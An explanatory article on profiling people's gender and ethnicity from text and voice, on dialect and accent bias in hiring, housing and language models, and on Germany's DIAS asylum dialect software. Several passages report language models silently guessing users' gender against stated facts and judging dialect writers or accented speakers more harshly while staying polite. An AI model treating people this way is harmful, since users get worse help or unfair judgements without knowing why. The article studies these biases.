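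Most clusters leaned strongly towards one gender, but clusters that leaned the same way could write differently. Women on the whole used fewer dictionary words than men, but the most female cluster, which was 90% women and wrote about recipes and fabric, used more than men did. Men mentioned named people, companies and teams more often than women did. Yet women in the clusters devoted to sport, politics and technology mentioned them about as often as the men in those clusters, and more often than the average man. The overall difference in names seems to come from how many men and women write about each subject, rather than from a male way of writing.

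The sorting put 1,242 men in mostly female clusters and 1,052 women in mostly male ones, roughly one man in five and one woman in six. Some may have had the wrong label, because the team inferred gender from first names. But a second result suggests that most were labelled correctly, and that people appear to write partly like those they exchange messages with. On average, 58% of the people a woman regularly exchanged messages with were women. Among the tenth of women whose language the classifier rated least female, the figure was 40%. The pattern for men was similar.

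*Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard* (Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues, 2014) describes an online game in which the pooled guesses of players gave the wrong gender for 16% of Twitter users. One user was a 16-year-old boy whose tweets were full of hearts and affectionate messages. Of the 181 players who saw them, 77% thought he was a girl. He talked mostly with girls on Twitter, and the researchers suggest that he had adapted to their style.

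Each of the 200 Dutch users in the game received about 210 guesses. Individual players who made at least seven guesses were wrong 29% of the time, while the pooled guesses were wrong for 32 users, or 16%. Pooling removed many readers' individual mistakes, but it could not help when a writer misled most readers. A classifier trained on other people's tweets got 62 of the 200 users wrong, including 21 of the 32 that the pooled guesses got wrong. If the two sets of errors had been unrelated, they would have shared about ten users. The players and the software had learned much the same expectations, so they misjudged many of the same people.

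Current language models can make this kind of mistake too, though some do much better than others. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested how well six models could infer age from three handwritten exam answers about happiness, by students aged 17, 28 and 45. The youngest student had written the most formal answer. When the models had to match the answers to the writers' ages and genders, Claude Fable 5 placed his correctly in 33 of 36 trials and DeepSeek V4 in 4 of 42. Across all three answers, DeepSeek was right 23% of the time but reported an average confidence of 88%. For five of the six models, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or inversely related to it. Three texts cannot show how common such errors are, but they show that a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether a writer is an exception.

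### From dialect to ethnicity

Guessing ethnicity from dialect takes two steps. Software first classifies whether a person uses African American English (AAE), and then someone infers that the person is African American. The second step can fail even if the first is perfect, because AAE speakers and African Americans are overlapping but not identical groups.

Suppose that 8.6% of a city's residents are African American, that 60% of them use AAE in their posts, and that 2% of other residents do too, perhaps because they grew up in the same neighborhoods. Among 1,000 residents, a perfect AAE detector would flag about 52 African Americans and 18 other people, so about 74% of the people it flagged would be African American. It would miss the 34 African Americans who write in another variety. The same person may also write one tweet in AAE and the next in standard English, and Blodgett and colleagues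 designed their model to allow for this.

Links between language and group are uneven in real data too. In the survey by Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar, slang spellings such as "kno" and "wit" correlated at 0.28 with being African American, after controlling for age, gender, education and income. For words with a dropped g, such as "callin", the correlation was 0.17, which is unsurprising because many other groups also drop it. Both figures are low partly because African Americans made up under a tenth of the sample. With equal amounts of training data, the classifier also recognised African American women better than African American men, with a ROC-AUC of 0.858 against 0.772. A single accuracy figure for "African American users" therefore hides the difference between women and men.

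### Categories that do not fit and labels that somebody guessed

A program that can answer only "male" or "female" gives a wrong answer for every non-binary person, however much text it has. The usual accuracy scores don't reveal this, because the test data use the same two categories. *Gendering algorithms in social media*, a pilot survey of 109 Twitter users, found that the platform had inferred the wrong gender for nearly 20% of them, and least often for straight men. The sample is too small for exact comparisons between groups, and the platform may use much besides language to infer gender. *User perceptions of misgendering algorithms*, a later survey of 1,523 people by Fosch-Villaronga, Mut-Piña and colleagues, also attributes many such errors to the two-way classification.

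Ethnic categories have the same problem. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar removed 153 people who called themselves multiracial and 40 who chose "other", because these groups were small and mixed. That is understandable in a study, but the resulting four-way classifier would be wrong about all 193, nearly 5% of the people surveyed, and its published accuracy does not include those errors.

In other datasets, annotators guessed the labels. Flekova, Carpenter and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing Biases in Human Perception of User Age and Gender from Text*, measured how such labels affect a classifier. They showed annotators 20 tweets at a time from 2,607 people whose gender the researchers knew. Nine annotators judged each person, and the majority was right 85.8% of the time. The researchers then trained two classifiers on the same tweets, one with the true labels and one with the annotators' guesses,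 and tested both on 11,196 other people.

The classifier trained on true gender labels was right 85.3% of the time, and the one trained on annotators' guesses was right 83.4%. The small loss in accuracy fell mainly on men. The share of men correctly identified dropped from 86% to 79%, because annotators had often mistaken men for women and the software learned to do the same. The annotators' stereotypes mostly matched real differences, such as men writing more about sport and business, but the annotators relied on them too heavily.

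Labels made by machines can have the same fault. In *Polarization by Default* (2026), Pagan and his three co-authors had two small language models label Twitter users from their profiles and posts, and kept a label only when both models gave the same one. The models agreed 79% of the time. Agreement is weak evidence of accuracy if both models learned the same stereotypes, and the rule leaves out the people who are hard to classify. In their later study, the same four researchers used survey answers instead, explaining that inferred labels may be circular because the word associations that produce a label may also drive the behaviour being measured.

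### Whether weak clues add up

A profiling program can combine spelling, grammar, topics and names instead of relying on one feature, and many weak clues might together make a strong one.

Several weak clues can together give strong evidence about an individual if they are independent within each group, meaning that among people of the same group, knowing whether someone shows one clue does not help to predict whether they show another. The likelihood ratios then multiply. Five clues that are each twice as common in the group as outside it have a combined ratio of 2⁵ = 32. If the group is 8.6% of the population, those five clues raise the probability of membership to 75%, and ten such clues raise it to 99%.

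Clues from the same source do not multiply in this way. In the invented city, software might find the habitual "be" in someone's posts, then a missing "is", then multiple negation. Each feature makes it more certain that the person uses AAE. But AAE is only 30 times as common among African Americans there as among other residents (60% ÷ 2%). If AAE users in both groups write alike, no number of AAE features can raise the likelihood ratio above 30 or the probability that the person is African American above 74%. A program that multiplied a separate ratio for every feature would wrongly report near certainty.

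Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar tested how much other clues improved a classifier that counted words in tweets. Adding emotions, topics, parts of speech and other measures of the same tweets raised its ROC-AUC by only 0.004 for African American users and 0.002 for Latino users. Adding an analysis of surnames then raised it by another 0.071 for Latino users and 0.051 for Asian users. A surname comes from a person's family and has little to do with how they write, so it added new information.

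Bamman and colleagues found that an additional clue may add no new information. Without any text, the gender of a user's contacts correctly predicted the user's own gender 63% of the time, compared with 56% for always answering "man". Once the classifier had 1,000 words from the user, adding the contacts no longer improved its accuracy, although adding more words still did. A woman who talks mostly with men tends to write more like them, so both clues tend to be wrong about her. In Flekova and colleagues' study, by contrast, human readers and software made partly different mistakes, so combining their guesses raised accuracy to 87.7%, compared with 85.8% for the readers alone and 82.9% for the software alone.

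Group patterns come closest to settling individual cases for gender. The two main categories are about equally common and a long posting history contains many clues, so an accuracy near 90% is realistic. Most of the remaining errors involve people whose interests, friends or style are atypical for their gender. Guessing that someone belongs to a rarer group takes much stronger clues, because few people belong to it. The clues that do settle a case are often disclosures, such as "my wife and I" or "as a Black woman", and the second does not depend on any average difference between groups.

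### What a wrong guess can do

Inaccurate guesses can harm people too, not only accurate ones. In the first invented example, the detector correctly flagged 60 people and wrongly flagged 91, so anyone who acted on its flags would treat most of those people as members of a group they did not belong to.

A chatbot can act on a guess without announcing it. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) reports that language models inferred users' gender from stereotyped interests, in some cases after the user had stated a different gender. In one example, Google's Gemma 2 9B takes a man for a woman after he discusses clothing design with it. The researchers examined the models' internal signals and their answers to questions that depended on who the user was. They warn that such guesses may change the quality of a reply as well as its content. The man in the example could get worse advice and have no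 way to find out why.

A group resemblance can also put suspicion on the wrong person. Wyss and Overdorf (2025), in *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media*, studied software that identifies which of several people wrote a text. They trained it on about 5,000 words from each of a set of Reddit users who had stated their gender, age or native language beside their usernames. When the true author was among the 4, 8 or 16 suspects, the software was about equally accurate for every group. When the researchers removed the true author, so that any answer was wrong, the software tended to pick someone who shared the author's gender, age group or language background, even for texts in the author's usual style.

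The software looked for the most similar writing and had no instruction to guess anyone's gender or age. But people from the same group write somewhat alike. If a moderator used the software to find the owner of an abusive account, and the owner was not among the suspects, the moderator would ban an innocent person from the owner's group more often than chance would predict.

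## Discrimination by dialect and accent when no group is named

Groups can receive different treatment even when nobody tries to guess who belongs to them. Suppose a company uses a program to screen job applicants by their writing. The program rejects 20% of applicants who write in standard English and 30% of equally qualified applicants who write in African American English (AAE). It treats all AAE writers alike, and the company has no record of anyone's ethnicity. But in the invented city where 60% of African Americans and 2% of other residents use AAE, the rejection rates still differ by ethnicity:

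- African Americans: 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 20% = 26%
- Other residents: 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 20% = 20.2%

The dialect acts as a proxy for ethnicity. Human managers could produce the same numbers in two ways. One might hear AAE, conclude that the applicant is Black and act on a prejudice against Black people. Another might think AAE sounds careless, without thinking about ethnicity.

Comparing real applicants cannot show how much the dialect itself matters, because AAE speakers also differ from other people, on average, in where they live and what they write about. Researchers therefore use the matched guise, an experiment that presents the same message in two varieties. If the versions differ in nothing else, any difference in treatment comes from the variety. Most disputes about these experiments concern whether the versions also differed in some other way.

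### One caller, three varieties

*Perceptual and Phonetic Experiments on American English Dialect Identification* (Purnell, Idsardi and Baugh, 1999) describes a telephone experiment that grew out of John Baugh's own search for an apartment around San Francisco. Baugh, an African American linguist who grew up in inner-city Philadelphia and Los Angeles, can speak AAE, Chicano English and standard American English. He called landlords who had advertised in newspapers, phoning each one three times, once in each variety, in random order and at least 30 minutes apart. He opened every call with the same sentence about the advertised apartment, but gave a different name and return number for each variety.

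The table gives the share of calls that led to an appointment to see the apartment.

| Area | White residents | AAE | Chicano English | Standard English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Palo Alto | 31.7% | 79.3% | 61.9% | 57.6% |
| Oakland | 32.5% | 72.0% | 58.3% | 68.7% |
| San Francisco | 53.6% | 63.5% | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| Palo Alto | 84.9% | 48.3% | 31.9% | 63.1% |
| Woodside | 94.7% | 28.7% | 21.8% | 70.1% |

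In Woodside, Baugh got an appointment more than twice as often when he used standard English as when he used AAE. Woodside had the smallest sample, but the percentages correspond to 61 and 25 appointments from 87 calls in each variety, a difference far too large to be chance. His calls in standard English succeeded fairly often in every area, so Woodside's landlords were not generally reluctant to show their apartments.

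The obvious weakness is that Baugh made all the calls himself and knew the study's hypothesis. He might have unintentionally sounded less friendly or less confident in the nonstandard varieties. But that would have lowered their success everywhere, and in East Palo Alto and Oakland AAE did better than standard English. His manner alone could explain this pattern only if it changed from one area to another. This is possible, since he could have known which area he was calling, but the landlords' reactions are a more likely explanation.

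The names the caller gave are harder to rule out as an explanation. If the name he used with Chicano English sounded Hispanic, some landlords may have reacted to that instead of his accent. Landlords in expensive areas may also have taken a nonstandard dialect as a sign of low income, and so discriminated by class as much as by ethnicity.

To check whether Baugh was performing stereotypes, the researchers also played recordings of him and 20 other speakers to 421 Stanford students, who chose each speaker's ethnicity and gender from six combinations. The students identified Baugh as intended 84% of the time in AAE, 91% in Chicano English and 86% in standard English, about as often as they correctly identified the other speakers. They recognised the varieties, but they would probably have recognised a caricature too.

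In another test, 50 white students at the University of Delaware heard only the word "hello", which lasted less than half a second. They identified the variety correctly 72% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. They recognised standard English 88% of the time and Chicano English 80%, but AAE only 46%, and they mistook AAE for standard English almost as often. Purnell and colleagues suggest that Baugh's Chicano English may have been more noticeable than his AAE. The lower success of his Chicano English with landlords is therefore not good evidence that Hispanic callers face more discrimination than Black callers.

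A caller with only one voice could not have detected this discrimination, because a landlord can say that the apartment is taken and the caller has no reason to doubt it.

### Pay, hiring and trust

People who speak nonstandard varieties also tend to earn less. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) cites research that found this for AAE speakers. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar result for German dialect speakers and another study that found they were at a disadvantage in personnel selection.

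The effect of speech on wages is harder to isolate than its effect on the outcome of a phone call. German dialects are more common outside cities, where pay is often lower, so dialect speakers could earn less even if no employer minded how they spoke. They are also more often older and male, which would tend to raise their average pay and hide part of any penalty. Jobs can also affect speech. People in well-paid jobs may adopt standard forms because of the company they keep, as the staff at Saks may have done. A convincing wage study therefore has to compare people with similar schooling, jobs and regions, and even then it cannot vary one person's speech as Baugh did.

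Experiments on listeners give more direct evidence of cause. In one that Hofmann and colleagues describe, a Black speaker gave an alibi in either AAE or standard English. Listeners thought the speaker was more criminal, less educated, less trustworthy and harder to understand when the alibi was in AAE.

Listeners may trust a speaker less because the speech is hard to understand. In an experiment that Harvard Business Review (2026) describes, accented speech took listeners more effort to follow and seemed less warm and trustworthy. A listener with no opinion about a group might therefore still rate its members lower. Sending out written material before a meeting would help people who find an accent tiring, but it would do little about listeners who look down on the speaker's group.

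### Language models judging the writers of tweets

Hofmann and colleagues adapted the matched guise to language models. They took 2,019 tweets in AAE, each with a translation into standard English. One tweet about waking up from a bad dream began "I be so happy" in AAE and "I am so happy" in the translation. The researchers put each version into a phrase such as "a person who says ... tends to be" and measured the probability the model assigned to next words such as "intelligent" or "lazy". They also tested 2,000 unrelated tweets in each variety, since real applicants do not write the same things. The two tests gave broadly the same results.

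They ran this on 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. None of the prompts mentioned race. For three of the models, the five adjectives most strongly linked to AAE included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". These three were also among the five that Americans most often chose to describe African Americans in surveys from 1933 and 1951.

The models then matched the writers to jobs. They linked AAE least with jobs such as professor, psychologist and economist, and most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard. Jobs more strongly linked to AAE generally had lower prestige, although the strength of the link accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in prestige between jobs.

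In an imaginary criminal trial where the only evidence was one text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When they had to sentence a murderer to life in prison or death, they chose death 27.7% of the time for AAE and 22.8% for standard English.

The model convicted 62.1% of standard English speakers based on a single tweet, which no court would do. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how many real defendants a legal tool would harm. But the difference in conviction rates between the varieties is meaningful, because nothing about the crime changed between them.

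### Favourable statements about a named group

The same models associated much more positive adjectives with Black people when the researchers asked about them directly. Hofmann and colleagues scored each model's adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). Comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 is especially useful because OpenAI had trained the later model on human feedback, meaning people's judgements of which answers were better.

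| Model | Adjectives for African Americans, named | Adjectives for a writer of AAE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, without human feedback | 0.22 | −1.15 |
| GPT-3.5, with human feedback | 1.05 | −1.03 |

Training with human feedback made models' statements about the named group much more favourable but barely changed their reaction to the dialect. Larger models showed less prejudice than smaller ones against the named group but more against the dialect. The researchers think this is because developers know about open racism and remove it, whereas the usual feedback data contains no examples that teach a model to treat African American English and standard English alike. The feedback process may even favour standard English. *Rejected Dialects*, by Mire, Aysola and colleagues, examines biases against African American language in the reward models that guide this training.

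A company that tests its model only by asking about Black people could therefore find nothing wrong. But the two columns come from slightly different questions, one about a whole group and the other about the writer of a particular tweet. The same problem affects the paper's claim that the models' stereotypes about AAE speakers are worse than any ever recorded in people, because the people in those surveys chose adjectives for a named group. They might have been harsher if asked to judge the writers of tweets.

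The tweets differ in more than dialect. In the example about the bad dream, the AAE version has "cus" where the standard version has "because", but many people who do not speak AAE also write "cus". Some of the effect could come from a bias against informal spelling, so Hofmann and colleagues tested eight AAE features separately, including the habitual "be" and the missing "is". Each one produced the stereotypes on its own. They also tested Appalachian English and text full of random errors, and found that neither a general bias against dialects nor a general bias against errors was enough to explain the results.

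### German dialects and forced choices

Bui and colleagues, including Hofmann, applied the same idea to German with ten newer models, including GPT-5 Mini. They collected 350 Wikipedia texts in seven regional dialects, such as Bavarian and Low German, and had GPT-4o translate them into standard German. A native speaker corrected the translations. Each model then received both versions, labelled as the work of "Writer A" and "Writer B", and was asked to choose which writer suited which job, house or workshop.

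Given a pair of jobs such as psychiatrist and farmworker, GPT-5 Mini assigned the dialect writer the one needing less education about 95% of the time. The topic of the text made little difference. Distorting half the words in the standard text produced less bias than the dialect did on every trait except friendliness, so apparent typing errors do not fully explain the bias. As in English, larger models were more biased than smaller ones from the same family.

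Naming the group had the opposite effect from the one Hofmann and colleagues found. Models that were told only that one person "writes in Bavarian German dialect" were usually more biased than models that were given the text itself. A likely reason is that developers train their models to avoid negative statements about race but have paid little attention to dialect, so the models have had little training to avoid calling Bavarians uneducated.

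The very high figures are partly due to the test's design. For each job, the model had to choose between two writers knowing only how they wrote, so even a faint association could decide nearly every case the same way. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) tests this effect in English by having models rate AAE tweets and their standard translations either one at a time or in pairs, and reports that pairing made the bias worse. Software that ranks job applicants against each other may therefore penalise a dialect more than software that scores each application alone.

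### Separating race from prestige

AAE is both associated with Black speakers and low in prestige, so comparing it with standard American English cannot show whether a model is responding to race or to prestige. To separate the two, Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji at Dalhousie University in Canada added two Nigerian varieties to the comparison, in a study that won a best paper award in 2026. Nigerian Standard English is formal, while Nigerian Pidgin has much less prestige.

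According to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), the researchers wrote 260 sets of sentences, each expressing one meaning in all four varieties. Ten models with downloadable weights judged the writers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates. The researchers measured how strongly each model relied on words such as "trustworthy" and "shady", and collected more than half a million scores.

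If the models were reacting only to race, both Nigerian varieties should do badly. If they were reacting only to prestige, Nigerian Standard English should do about as well as the American standard, while Pidgin and AAE should do worse. The study found the models attached different stereotypes to different varieties. Orji argues that any difference must come from the dialect because the four versions mean the same thing. This argument holds only if the versions are also equally formal, which is hard to arrange because Pidgin is seldom used in official letters.

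People may accept a stranger as a tenant but not in their own home, and a model trained on human writing could have learned the same reluctance. Changing the scenario from tenant to roommate tests for this, which other studies do not do.

### Accents in speech models

Speech models can react to an accent as well as to grammar, even if they cannot identify the accent. The three models that labelled almost everyone American were least helpful to people with an Eastern European accent, particularly women. Their answers stayed polite, so a user would have had little reason to suspect that the help was worse.

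In *VIBE*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested 12 speech models on recordings of 406 people reading the same English paragraph. The speakers' first languages were Spanish, Arabic, Mandarin, French, Korean and Russian. Each model had to suggest hobbies for the speaker, write them a story about an imaginary person, profile them as a shopper, cast them in a film and assess them as a job candidate.

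The researchers measured how much the content of the answers varied between accents, on a scale from 0 (the same mix of answers for every accent) to 100 (no overlap). The average was 12.3 for hobbies, 11.7 for shopping, 9.9 for stories and 8.3 for casting, but only 2.3 for job candidates. Some of each figure is due to chance, because with about 68 speakers per accent the mix of answers would differ even if accent had no effect.

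The low score for job candidates is only partly reassuring. Four of the 12 models scored exactly 0, which is unlikely unless they gave nearly everyone the same assessment. When Lin and colleagues used another set of recordings, in which 24 people each read 400 sentences, the average score for job candidates was still only 2.0, but the differences were statistically significant for seven models. The scale also measures only how much the assessments differ, so it cannot show which accents got the worse ones, and the study had no native speakers for comparison.

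Small effects can also be statistically significant when there is a lot of data. *VoiceBBQ* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2025) tested two models on questions about people in short scenarios, read aloud by synthetic voices with American or British accents. The accent should have made no difference, since it belonged to the narrator. It hardly affected Qwen2-Audio's answers. LLaMA-Omni changed enough answers about rich and poor people for the difference to be highly significant, but its measured bias shifted by only about one point in a hundred, so many of the changes must have cancelled out.

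The strongest evidence that a voice alone can change a model's judgement concerns gender. Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, played models recordings of women and men saying the same words, then asked which of two terms fitted the speaker, such as "lawyer" or "legal assistant". For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the odds of choosing the stereotypically male job were 1.9 times as high for a man's voice as for a woman's. When the model was instead given a written version with a male or female name, the ratio was 1.3. Models that were bad at recognising gender showed almost no such bias, so the bias probably depends on the model first detecting the speaker's gender.

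*Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) found that nine speech models were fairly robust to the speaker's gender but highly sensitive to the language used and to the order of the answer options. Researchers who always list the options in the same order could easily mistake a model's habit of picking the first one for prejudice.

### Different clues, different conclusions

If dialect affected a model's answers only by indicating that the user is Black, a name or an outright statement of race should affect them similarly. Tonneau and colleagues tested this by comparing how three models treated Black and White users across the four clues in their 14.8 million requests for advice: AAE, a first name, an earlier conversation and a statement of race.

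In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice tested, at least one clue indicated that Black users got higher figures or more "yes" answers than White users, while another indicated the reverse, and the difference was too large to be chance. Judged against the majority of clues, a test that relied on just one would have got the direction wrong 32.4% of the time. The majority is not necessarily right, but this shows how much the verdict depends on the researcher's choice of clue.

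Of the clues tested, dialect differed most from the others in how it changed a model's answers. The researchers measured the change each clue produced on each request, then correlated these changes between clues. The correlation was 0.84 between names and stated race, but averaged only 0.49 between African American English (AAE) and the other clues. Names and earlier conversations mostly produced little difference between Black and White users, so an audit based on names could fail to detect that a model treats AAE speakers differently.

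When asked to guess the user's race from requests in AAE, GPT-5.2 guessed "Black" for only 9.7% of them, and OLMo 2, a small open model, never did. Yet dialect changed OLMo 2's answers more than any other model's, raising the outcome by 4% and 8% in two kinds of advice and lowering it by 8% in the third. The form of a sentence can evidently affect a model's answers even if the model doesn't classify the writer, just as it affects the manager who thinks AAE sounds careless.

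Part of the reaction could be to simple writing in general rather than to race. The AAE versions scored as easier to read on a standard formula based on word and sentence length, and readability predicted the answers in all nine combinations. A White user who wrote short, plain sentences might therefore receive some of the same treatment.

A dialect effect in a matched test is good evidence that grammar or spelling influenced a decision when it should not have, if the translation kept the meaning. It does not show that the model recognised the writer as Black, or that the model would treat a Black person who writes standard English any worse. It does not measure how Black users fare overall, which also depends on how many of them write to chatbots in AAE and how often they use its features. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several realistic clues and reporting each result separately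 rather than as an average.

The effect is still harmful. The program in the invented company would reject 26% of African Americans and 20.2% of everyone else even if it had no concept of race, because it penalises AAE, which is much more common among African Americans.

### Why deleting ethnicity from the data does not help

A company that worries about discrimination might remove ethnicity from its data. This would change nothing in the example, because the program never used ethnicity. It would also do little for a new program trained on the company's past decisions. If managers had marked down applicants who wrote "my brother be working nights", the habitual "be" would predict rejection, and the program would learn to penalise it with or without a column for ethnicity. The program could still learn this if the company also deleted names and schools, because the grammar would remain in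 the text.

Deleting the column also makes the gap harder to find, because nobody can then compare rejection rates by ethnicity. An auditor with the data could still miss the problem by treating dialect as a legitimate difference between applicants. The program rejects 30% of AAE writers and 20% of standard English writers, whether or not they are African American. Adjusting for dialect therefore makes the 5.8-point gap disappear, even though dialect causes it. The adjustment would be justified only if the job required standard English, and many jobs do not.

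The gap between the dialects is larger, 30% against 20%. The gap between ethnic groups is smaller because 40% of African Americans in the city write standard English and avoid the penalty. With these numbers, an auditor would need more than twice as many applicants to detect the gap by ethnicity as to detect it by dialect.

One way for an auditor to make the comparison is to translate some applications into the other variety and run both versions through the program. This isolates the effect of the variety and needs no information about any real applicant's ethnicity or dialect, but the result depends on how closely the translations resemble real cover letters.

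The auditor can instead measure the dialect density of real applications and check whether it predicts rejection among people with similar qualifications. This captures how people write, but it means running a dialect detector on applicants who never agreed to it, which risks profiling them. One safeguard would be to give the scores only to the auditor and delete them after the audit, so that the people who make hiring decisions never see them.

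## Real uses, the harm to privacy, and the law

Germany's asylum office has run dialect software on applicants since 2017, and it keeps their recordings for ten years after a case is finally closed. An auditor, by contrast, can delete dialect scores once the audit is over.

### The German asylum office's dialect software

The Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) decides who receives protection in Germany. The decision depends heavily on an applicant's country of origin, and many applicants have no passport. The authorities had used linguists to check claims of origin since the 1990s, according to DW's *Speech software to test refugees' claims of origin* (2017), and in March 2017 the office announced that it would automate the check. *Germany to test dialect analysis software on asylum-seekers* (2017) reports that officials suspected some people from other Arab countries of claiming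 to be Syrian.

The Sussex Centre for Migration Research links the introduction of the software partly to the scandal of Franco A., a German far-right extremist who obtained protection by posing as a Syrian. That scandal broke in late April 2017, after the office had announced its trial, so it may have sped up the software's introduction but did not prompt it. DW (2017) also reports a newspaper's allegation that the office could have tested such software in 2016 but held back, partly because of data protection law.

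The software is called DIAS, a German abbreviation for "dialect identification assistant". Juliane Beck describes the procedure in Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026). If an applicant over 14 has no identity papers, or papers that look false, a member of staff dials an internal number and the applicant describes a picture over the phone in their mother tongue for two to three minutes. The software compares the recording with statistical models of several dialects and reports a percentage for each, such as 85% Gulf Arabic, 10% Levantine (which includes most Syrian speech) and 5% Maghrebi.

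The software analyses pronunciation, how often each sound occurs, and sentence structure, which are features of form rather than content. Having people describe a picture also limits what they can reveal about themselves through content.

### What the recognition rates mean

Most of the known figures come from answers that Germany's federal government, the Bundesregierung, gave to opposition members of parliament. The fullest answer, *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2022), gives the number of recordings behind each model and the recognition rate, apparently the share of test samples that the software classified correctly. The last Arabic figure comes from a later answer, *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2023).

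| Language | Training recordings in 2022 | Recognition rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic (Levantine, Maghrebi, Iraqi, Egyptian, Gulf) | 13,441 | about 80% until 2020, 85% in 2022, 87% in 2023 |
| Farsi and Dari | 2,373 | 73% |
| Pashto | 5,404 | 78% |

The office bought most of the recordings from the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania. The consortium's director, Mark Liberman, told AlgorithmWatch (*The BAMF's controversial dialect recognition software*) that he was sceptical about training a machine to tell Farsi, Dari and Pashto apart, though he stressed that he was no expert on those languages.

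When members of parliament asked for the error rate, the government replied that there was none, because a result is only an indication of origin and has no value as proof. BAMF (2022) gave the same reply to a freedom of information request. But assigning a test recording to the wrong dialect is an error, whatever officials later do with the result. An 85% recognition rate means the software got about 15 recordings in 100 wrong.

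Suppose 1,000 applicants say they are Syrian, and 900 of them are telling the truth. If the software misjudges 15% of both groups, it contradicts 135 truthful applicants and 85 untruthful ones, so about 61% of the people it contradicts are telling the truth. The 15% is an average over five dialect groups, and the government has not published a rate for each.

It has published how often the result supported what applicants said about themselves. The table covers first-time applicants without a passport, by recorded nationality.

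| Nationality | Result supported the applicant, 2021 | First half of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco | 95.5% | 97.0% |
| Algeria | 92.3% | 95.8% |
| Iraq | 88.4% | 84.9% |
| Syria | 69.1% | 70.7% |
| Egypt | 66.7% | 59.4% |
| Sudan | 53.8% | 29.4% |
| Yemen | 91.3% | 27.8% |

The figure for Yemenis fell from 91% to 28% within months. The office tested about 470 Yemenis in 2021 and about 190 in the first half of 2022, so the drop reflects more than a few odd cases. A change in how the software handles Yemeni speech seems a likelier cause than Yemenis suddenly lying about their origin on this scale. The office retrained its Arabic models for the first time in 2021, and none of the software's five Arabic groups is specifically Yemeni or Sudanese.

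In the first half of 2022, the software's results did not support the origin of 29% of applicants recorded as Syrian. That could be because a fifth of them were lying and the software was wrong 15% of the time, or because nobody was lying and the software was wrong 29% of the time. The second explanation is plausible because many Arabic speakers in eastern Syria talk much like their neighbours in Iraq.

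### How caseworkers use the result, and the criticism

The report goes into the applicant's file, and the caseworker uses it to prepare questions for the asylum hearing. If it conflicts with the applicant's account, the hearing is supposed to resolve the conflict. If serious doubts remain, the office can in exceptional cases commission a linguist, who works from a new recording. The government does not count how often this happens.

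An internal instruction, *Sprachbiometrie DA AVS*, describes the software as an optional aid that helps applicants make their statements credible. A "Levantine" result does help someone who really is from Aleppo but has lost their papers, and in the first half of 2023 the result supported the applicant in 81% of cases. The government warns that staff enter these figures by hand and that the figures are not very reliable.

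Critics doubt that caseworkers treat the result as only one clue among many. Beck points out that speech is often the only reliable evidence of origin apart from the applicant's own account. She adds that the office does not train its staff on how the software works or on people's tendency to trust machines too much, and cannot say how much weight the result carries in decisions. No study has measured that weight, so the claim that the result is often decisive rests on practitioners' experience.

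The software is also poorly suited to some speakers. People who come from border regions, speak a minority dialect, or have spent years in other countries may match none of the models. Staff cannot easily exclude them in advance, because they run the test when they don't know where someone is from. The office says linguists check its training data, but according to Beck the last proper check was in 2023 and the office has bought no new data since.

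Applicants have few ways to contest a result. The refugee organisation PRO ASYL reports in its *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (2026) that the office refused to release the test pictures and its data protection assessment, arguing that applicants could use them to cheat. That argument is reasonable for the pictures, since people could rehearse a description in another dialect, but weaker for the assessment, because the office could black out the sensitive passages. A technical university in Nuremberg evaluated the software in 2024, but the results remain unpublished, and Beck found no pending court cases about the software.

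### Present status

Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees now uses its dialect recognition software, DIAS, far less than it did, according to figures in the Bundesregierung's *Einsatz der Dialekterkennungssoftware DIAS im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (20 November 2026).

| Year | First asylum applications | Uses of the software | Uses per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
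| 2022 | 217,774 | 28,595 | 13.1 |
| 2023 | 329,120 | 43,231 | 13.1 |
| 2024 | 229,751 | 5,376 | 2.3 |
| 2025 | 113,236 | 2,942 | 2.6 |
| 2026, to 31 October | 56,942 | 2,983 | 5.2 |

The fall in applications explains only a small part of the drop in 2024. The office had stopped testing Pashto speakers in April 2023 to speed up their cases, even though the tool was meant to make caseworkers' jobs easier. But that cannot be the main cause either, since 2023 was still the busiest year.

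Whether the office tests someone also depends on where they apply. In 2024, five of its branches, including Heidelberg and Schwerin, carried out 86% of the tests, and many branches hardly used the software.

The government still defends the software, saying that its results can neither confirm nor refute an applicant's origin and do not bind caseworkers. The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, is debating a bill on AI in migration administration. Köver and Biselli (2026) explain in *Automatisiert ins Risiko* that the bill would let the authorities train software on applicants' personal data, including biometric data and information about their religion or sexual orientation, subject to safeguards. It would also let them analyse past cases for patterns, such as whether people with certain names typically come from a certain region, an example given in the bill's explanatory notes.

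### Commercial uses and a police inquiry

Germany was the only country using such software on asylum seekers when Beck wrote in June 2026. Commercial uses are harder to document. Several of the best-known examples are patents, which show only that a company wanted to own an idea. In 2021 Spotify received a patent for choosing music partly by inferring a listener's emotional state, gender, age or accent from their speech. After protests, it said it had never used the technology in its products and had no plans to.

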